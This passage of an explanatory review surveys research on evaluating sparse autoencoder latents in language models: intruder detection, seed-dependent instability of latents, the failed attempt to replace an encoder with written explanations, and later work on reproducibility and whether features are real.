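A low score on any of these tests can mean that the latent is hard to interpret or that the explanation is bad, as with the food latent. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose remove the explanation from the test. An evaluator sees five 32-token passages, four of which activate the latent. The fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one, and the evaluator has to find it. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The four passages have their active tokens marked, and the intruder has a similar number of random tokens marked.

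The July 2025 version of the paper reports results for 56 latents from four SAEs on SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. Human accuracy averaged 65% overall and 78% on passages with the strongest activations. A third of latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. In the ICLR 2026 version, with 105 latents, human accuracy was 64% and the correlation was 0.83. The evaluator needs to be a stronger model than Llama 3.1 8B, which got only 27% right.

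The human judges were the authors. They did not know how strongly the latent was active in the passages they saw, but they knew the method well and had a stake in the result. On 40 latents, two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.87, but each judge had seen only three to five sets of passages per latent. A test with outside judges would be more convincing.

Paulo and Belrose count a latent as interpretable if a person can tell which passages activate it, even if the person can't say why. Most evaluations assume instead that an interpretable latent must have a meaning that fits into a short sentence. Paulo and Belrose's definition is reasonable, because people often recognise a pattern before they can describe it. It also separates the quality of a latent from the skill of whoever describes it, which is useful for comparing SAEs. Paulo and Belrose had already tried, mostly without success,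 to replace latents with their written explanations, and under the new definition that failure wouldn't make the latents uninterpretable. But a high intruder score doesn't show what a latent represents, which a researcher who finds the latent in an attribution graph still needs to know.

Intruder detection also would not solve the problem that Heap and colleagues found, because four passages with the same marked word are easy to tell from a fifth without it, whether or not the language model has been trained.

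The paper's second method, example embedding scoring, is faster but weaker. It compares the vector *q* of a new passage with the vectors of known active passages *e*⁺ and inactive passages *e*⁻:

Δ = average cos(*q*, *e*⁺) − average cos(*q*, *e*⁻)

If a latent is interpretable, the passages that activate it should resemble one another, so Δ should be positive when *q* is active and negative when it is not. These scores correlated at only 0.48 with human accuracy on the intruder test, compared with 0.84 for Claude. Ordinary embedding models probably can't use the marks around the active tokens, so they compare whole passages instead. For the ICLR version, the authors fine-tuned a larger embedding model on the task.

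### Structured descriptions and labelled concepts

Another response to vague explanations is to make the language stricter. The July 2024 post had suggested a formal grammar for explanations, and Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, developed one. Its basic parts match an exact string, any form of a word, or any member of a category such as colours, and users can combine them or restrict them to a context. In this notation, the "stop" latent would be:

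`([:symbol don't:]|[:symbol won't:])[:symbol stop:]`

On GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, these descriptions were about as accurate as ordinary sentences. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 139 for a method based on Delphi's. They are also more consistent, which makes it easier to spot latents that do the same thing.

Another approach starts from concepts that people have already labelled. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched latents in image models to labels such as a bird's belly pattern. They then changed one attribute of an image at a time and checked whether the matching latents responded. Of the measures they tested, only theirs reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. The method requires labelled data and can find only concepts that someone thought to label. They have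 tested it only on image models.

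## Two experiments that limit what sparse autoencoders can claim

Some researchers hoped that SAEs would do more than describe individual latents. Paulo and Belrose quote Nelson Elhage and colleagues (2022), who wanted to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", and Chris Olah (2023), who hoped to check safety claims such as "a model will never lie". Using an SAE to list every feature assumes that the model has one true set of features and that the SAE can find it. If so, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same features.

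Researchers also hoped to rewrite networks in terms that people understand. In 2019, Evan Hubinger described "microscope AI", in which people would learn from a network's internal representations instead of deploying the network. Beth Barnes's "imitative generalisation" (2021) would optimise a network together with annotations that people can read. Paulo and Belrose tried a small version of this rewriting by replacing part of one layer with English explanations.

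### Changing only the random seed

For the seed experiment, Paulo trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 latents and used the same 8 billion training tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting weights.

The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, so latent 500 in one SAE need not correspond to latent 500 in the other. Paulo and Belrose therefore used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one pairing. It maximises

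Σ cos(*d*, π(*d*))

where the sum runs over the decoder vectors *d* of the first SAE, and π assigns each of them a different decoder vector from the second. They then repeated the pairing with the encoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

By this test, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. An EleutherAI blog post gives 53% for the same set-up, so the exact figure is uncertain. The similarities form two clusters, one high and one low, which gives some justification for the cutoff of 0.7.

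Paulo then trained seven more SAEs. On average, about 35% of the latents in one SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as he added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. On Llama 3.1 8B, two 131,000-latent SAEs shared only 30% of their latents.

Paulo and Belrose concluded that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale". The Llama result alone is weak evidence for this, because both the model and the SAE were larger. But overlap also fell on Pythia when they increased only the number of latents. It also fell when they increased *k*, and rose with longer training. They could not easily test larger SAEs, because pairing 131,000 latents took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

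Many unshared latents were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation had a detection score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of only 0.10, was active on characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair for its contrast, and most unshared latents had low or average scores. Still, a researcher who trains one SAE will miss some interpretable latents that training with another seed would have produced.

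Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the training problem's many local optima, because of which different starting points can lead to different solutions. TopK, the activation used in the SAEs that sparsify trains, may make this worse because a latent's value jumps to zero when it drops out of the largest *k*. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more across starting points than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity.

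The experiment is strong evidence against treating one SAE as a complete list of features. A complete list might still exist, since each SAE could be finding a different part of a very long list, but a researcher with a single SAE could not tell which of its latents belonged on it.

### Replacing an encoder with written explanations

The rewriting experiment used a skip transcoder on the same MLP, with 32,768 latents and *k* = 32. Paulo and Belrose kept its decoder but replaced its encoder, which calculates how active each latent is, with Llama 3 8B. They gave Llama each latent's explanation and a passage, and had it rate how strongly the latent should be active on the last token. They then averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Llama assigned to each. Doing this for every latent on 10,000 passages took more than 327 million predictions.

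Llama predicted far too much activity. To correct this, the researchers used quantile normalization, which replaces each prediction *p* with the true activation value of the same rank:

*a* = *F*⁻¹(*G*(*p*))

Here *G*(*p*) is the share of predictions for that latent that are no higher than *p*, and *F*⁻¹ gives the value at the same quantile of the latent's true activations. If a latent is truly active on one token in 1,000, only the top 0.1% of its predictions stay above zero. TopK then keeps the 32 largest values for each token.

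Even so, replacing all the latents was about as bad as setting the MLP's output to zero. The model's loss matched that of a Pythia checkpoint trained on 10% to 15% of the data. The transcoder with its original encoder had already raised the loss to that of a checkpoint trained on 25%. Without normalization, the researchers could not replace even 20% of the latents while preserving the model's performance. They got similar results with an SAE on the residual stream.

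The main problem was low specificity. Llama correctly predicted only about 80% of inactive latents to be inactive. On any token, 32 latents are active and 32,736 are not, so this means more than 6,500 false positives per token. A specificity of 99% would still produce about 327, or ten for every active latent. Llama would need about 99.9% just to have as many correct activations as false ones. Normalization removes most of the false positives, but it also sets many correct predictions to zero.

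An explanation can therefore do well on detection and still fail in this experiment. The detection test uses equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so wrongly accepting 5% of the inactive ones lowers accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points. In the rewriting experiment, the same error rate would add more than 1,600 false positives per token.

The result improved enough that the rewritten model did better than the model with a zeroed MLP when Paulo and Belrose normalized to the true activations on the test passages, instead of those on a separate sample of 10 million tokens. They expect that using 100,000 passages would give a similar improvement without this change, but they could not afford to test it. Sample size plausibly matters, since an average latent is active on only about ten of 10,000 tokens. However, the better result also relied on information about how often each latent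 was active in the test passages, which a real replacement for the encoder would not have.

Paulo and Belrose blame overly vague explanations, and suggest showing pairs of very similar latents to the explainer so that it can describe how they differ. The simulator, Llama 3 8B, may also have been too weak. It is a small model, and the similar Llama 3.1 8B later did poorly at intruder detection. A stronger model might have done better with the same explanations, but the rewrite would have worked only if that model had removed nearly all the false positives.

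### The view the authors drew

After the seed experiment, Paulo and Belrose described an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a universal list of the features the model truly uses. They see feature discovery as dividing activation space into useful categories, which people can divide further. On this view, two SAEs can learn different latents without either being wrong.

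Their narrower conclusion from the rewriting experiment was that an explanation has to identify the contexts where a latent is inactive as well as those where it is active, and that current explanations do this badly. They do not recommend giving up SAEs in either paper. The papers do not separate Belrose's views from Paulo's.

### How much the instability matters

Earlier studies found that SAEs trained on GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their latents. Those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU, so the high overlap is consistent with what Paulo and Belrose found. Nikita Balagansky and colleagues (2024) also matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. But Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all the SAEs in the Gemma 2 collection started from the same random seed, which probably made the matching easier.

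In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off that comes with the stability of ReLU SAEs. In their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the residual stream of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a latent with a similar decoder vector, and unstable if at most 5% did. The table compares four designs with about 60 active latents per token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

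| SAE design | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

ReLU is the most stable design but reconstructs activations least accurately. JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each latent, has about a third as many unstable latents as TopK and is nearly as accurate, although EleutherAI had speculated that the two would give very similar results. More training makes TopK more stable, but about 8% of its latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. These figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 35%, because these SAEs are half as wide and were trained on a different model, and their latents have to match only in their decoder vectors.

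Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents contribute less to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. They switched off random sets of each kind, using four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents are active less often. Switching off the unstable ones still did much less damage. Many unstable latents respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their explanations, compared with 11.3% for stable latents.

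Most of the differences between seeds seem minor, at least on average. This is less reassuring for someone who wants to check that a model never lies, because a latent that matters only in rare cases would barely affect the average.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable latents are different ways of describing the same region of activation space. If several features lie in one plane, two SAEs can cover that plane with different sets of directions. The team tested this on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in one plane. The SAEs found the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the directions they found in the plane reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time.

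In GPT-2, too, the unstable latents from different seeds covered much the same region. But that region was large, with an effective dimension about 60% of the whole space's, compared with about 80% for stable latents. Two SAEs can easily overlap in a region that large, so the overlap is a much weaker result than a match between individual latents.

Comparing SAEs trained with different seeds reveals one failure that explanation scores miss. Like Heap and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a model with random weights, in their case GPT-2. Explanation scores could again be high, but few of the latents were stable across seeds.

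### Making SAEs more reproducible

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that reproducibility should be a priority, and several groups have proposed ways to improve it. Thomas Fel and colleagues (2025) tie an SAE's decoder vectors to examples from the data, and Seonglae Cho and colleagues (2025) train SAEs on text written by the model itself. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds weight regularization and uses Paulo and Belrose's definition of shared features as one of its measures.

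Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the latents that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal SAE. The drawback is having to train several SAEs first.

Agreement between SAEs doesn't prove that their latents are features the model itself uses. Starting every SAE from the same seed, as Google DeepMind did, makes them more alike but no more accurate. An extra constraint on training could also lead every run to the same arbitrary division of activation space.

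The amount of training data also affects how many latents match. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) used Paulo and Belrose's test to compare SAEs trained on small amounts of data with ones trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of matching latents rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to its final quality with 5 million, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the latents are reproducible.

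Even 29% may be higher than different seeds would give. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matching latents have the same index in both SAEs. This would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights.

### Testing whether features are real

The most direct challenge to Paulo and Belrose's view is a theory in which true features do exist. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a model represents a text *x* as

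*f*(*x*) = *Az*(*x*)

where each column of *A* is the direction of one feature, and *z*(*x*) gives the strength of each feature in the text. At most *K* features are present at once. If the features occur in enough different combinations, no other dictionary can reproduce *f* exactly with fewer than *K* features per text. A dictionary with fewer features in total would need at least 2*K* for some texts.

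Peng and colleagues also prove that, under further conditions, an SAE too small to hold every feature finds the most common ones first. A larger SAE should therefore keep the features of a smaller one. They tested this prediction on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 latents had matches in the SAEs of all five larger sizes.

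This conflicts with the seed experiment less than it may seem. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or only 2% of the latents in the largest SAE. Two SAEs of that size could both contain all of those features and still differ in most of their other latents. Paulo and Belrose also found that the most frequently active latents tended to have counterparts in every SAE and the rarest in none, although the pattern was not consistent in between. Peng and colleagues' results are good evidence for a stable core of common features, at least in embedding models, but much weaker evidence that every latent in a large SAE is a true feature.

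The theory assumes conditions that would make an SAE's features unique, but according to *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), an annotated song about interpretability methods, these conditions are unlikely to hold in practice. Without them, even an SAE with no reconstruction error could have several equally good sets of latents.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a statistical test instead. He took the 512 most active latents of an SAE on Pythia 70M and made an artificial copy of each. The copies had similar correlations with one another but no link of their own to whether a film review was positive or negative. He then kept the 129 latents that predicted a review's sentiment clearly better than their copies did, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries.

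Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% represent noise or spurious correlations, but the test does not support this. A latent for percent signs would probably fail it, because percent signs are weak evidence of whether someone liked a film, but the model might well use that latent elsewhere. The method is useful for finding latents related to a particular task, but it cannot show which latents are real in general.

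### Doubts at Google DeepMind

Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, has also lowered his expectations, but for more practical reasons. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said he no longer expects interpretability to give a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking before companies deploy very capable ones. He explained that SAEs had not worked as well as first hoped, and that simpler methods such as probes had sometimes worked better. Nanda still thinks interpretability can be useful as one safeguard among several.

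Nanda mostly doubts that SAEs help with real tasks, while Paulo and Belrose doubt that the latents are the model's own units. An SAE can be useful for exploring a model even if training with another seed would give different latents. The blogger agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, calls the wider turn against SAEs "an overcorrection". Google DeepMind itself kept training SAEs and released the Gemma Scope 2 collection five months after Nanda's interview.
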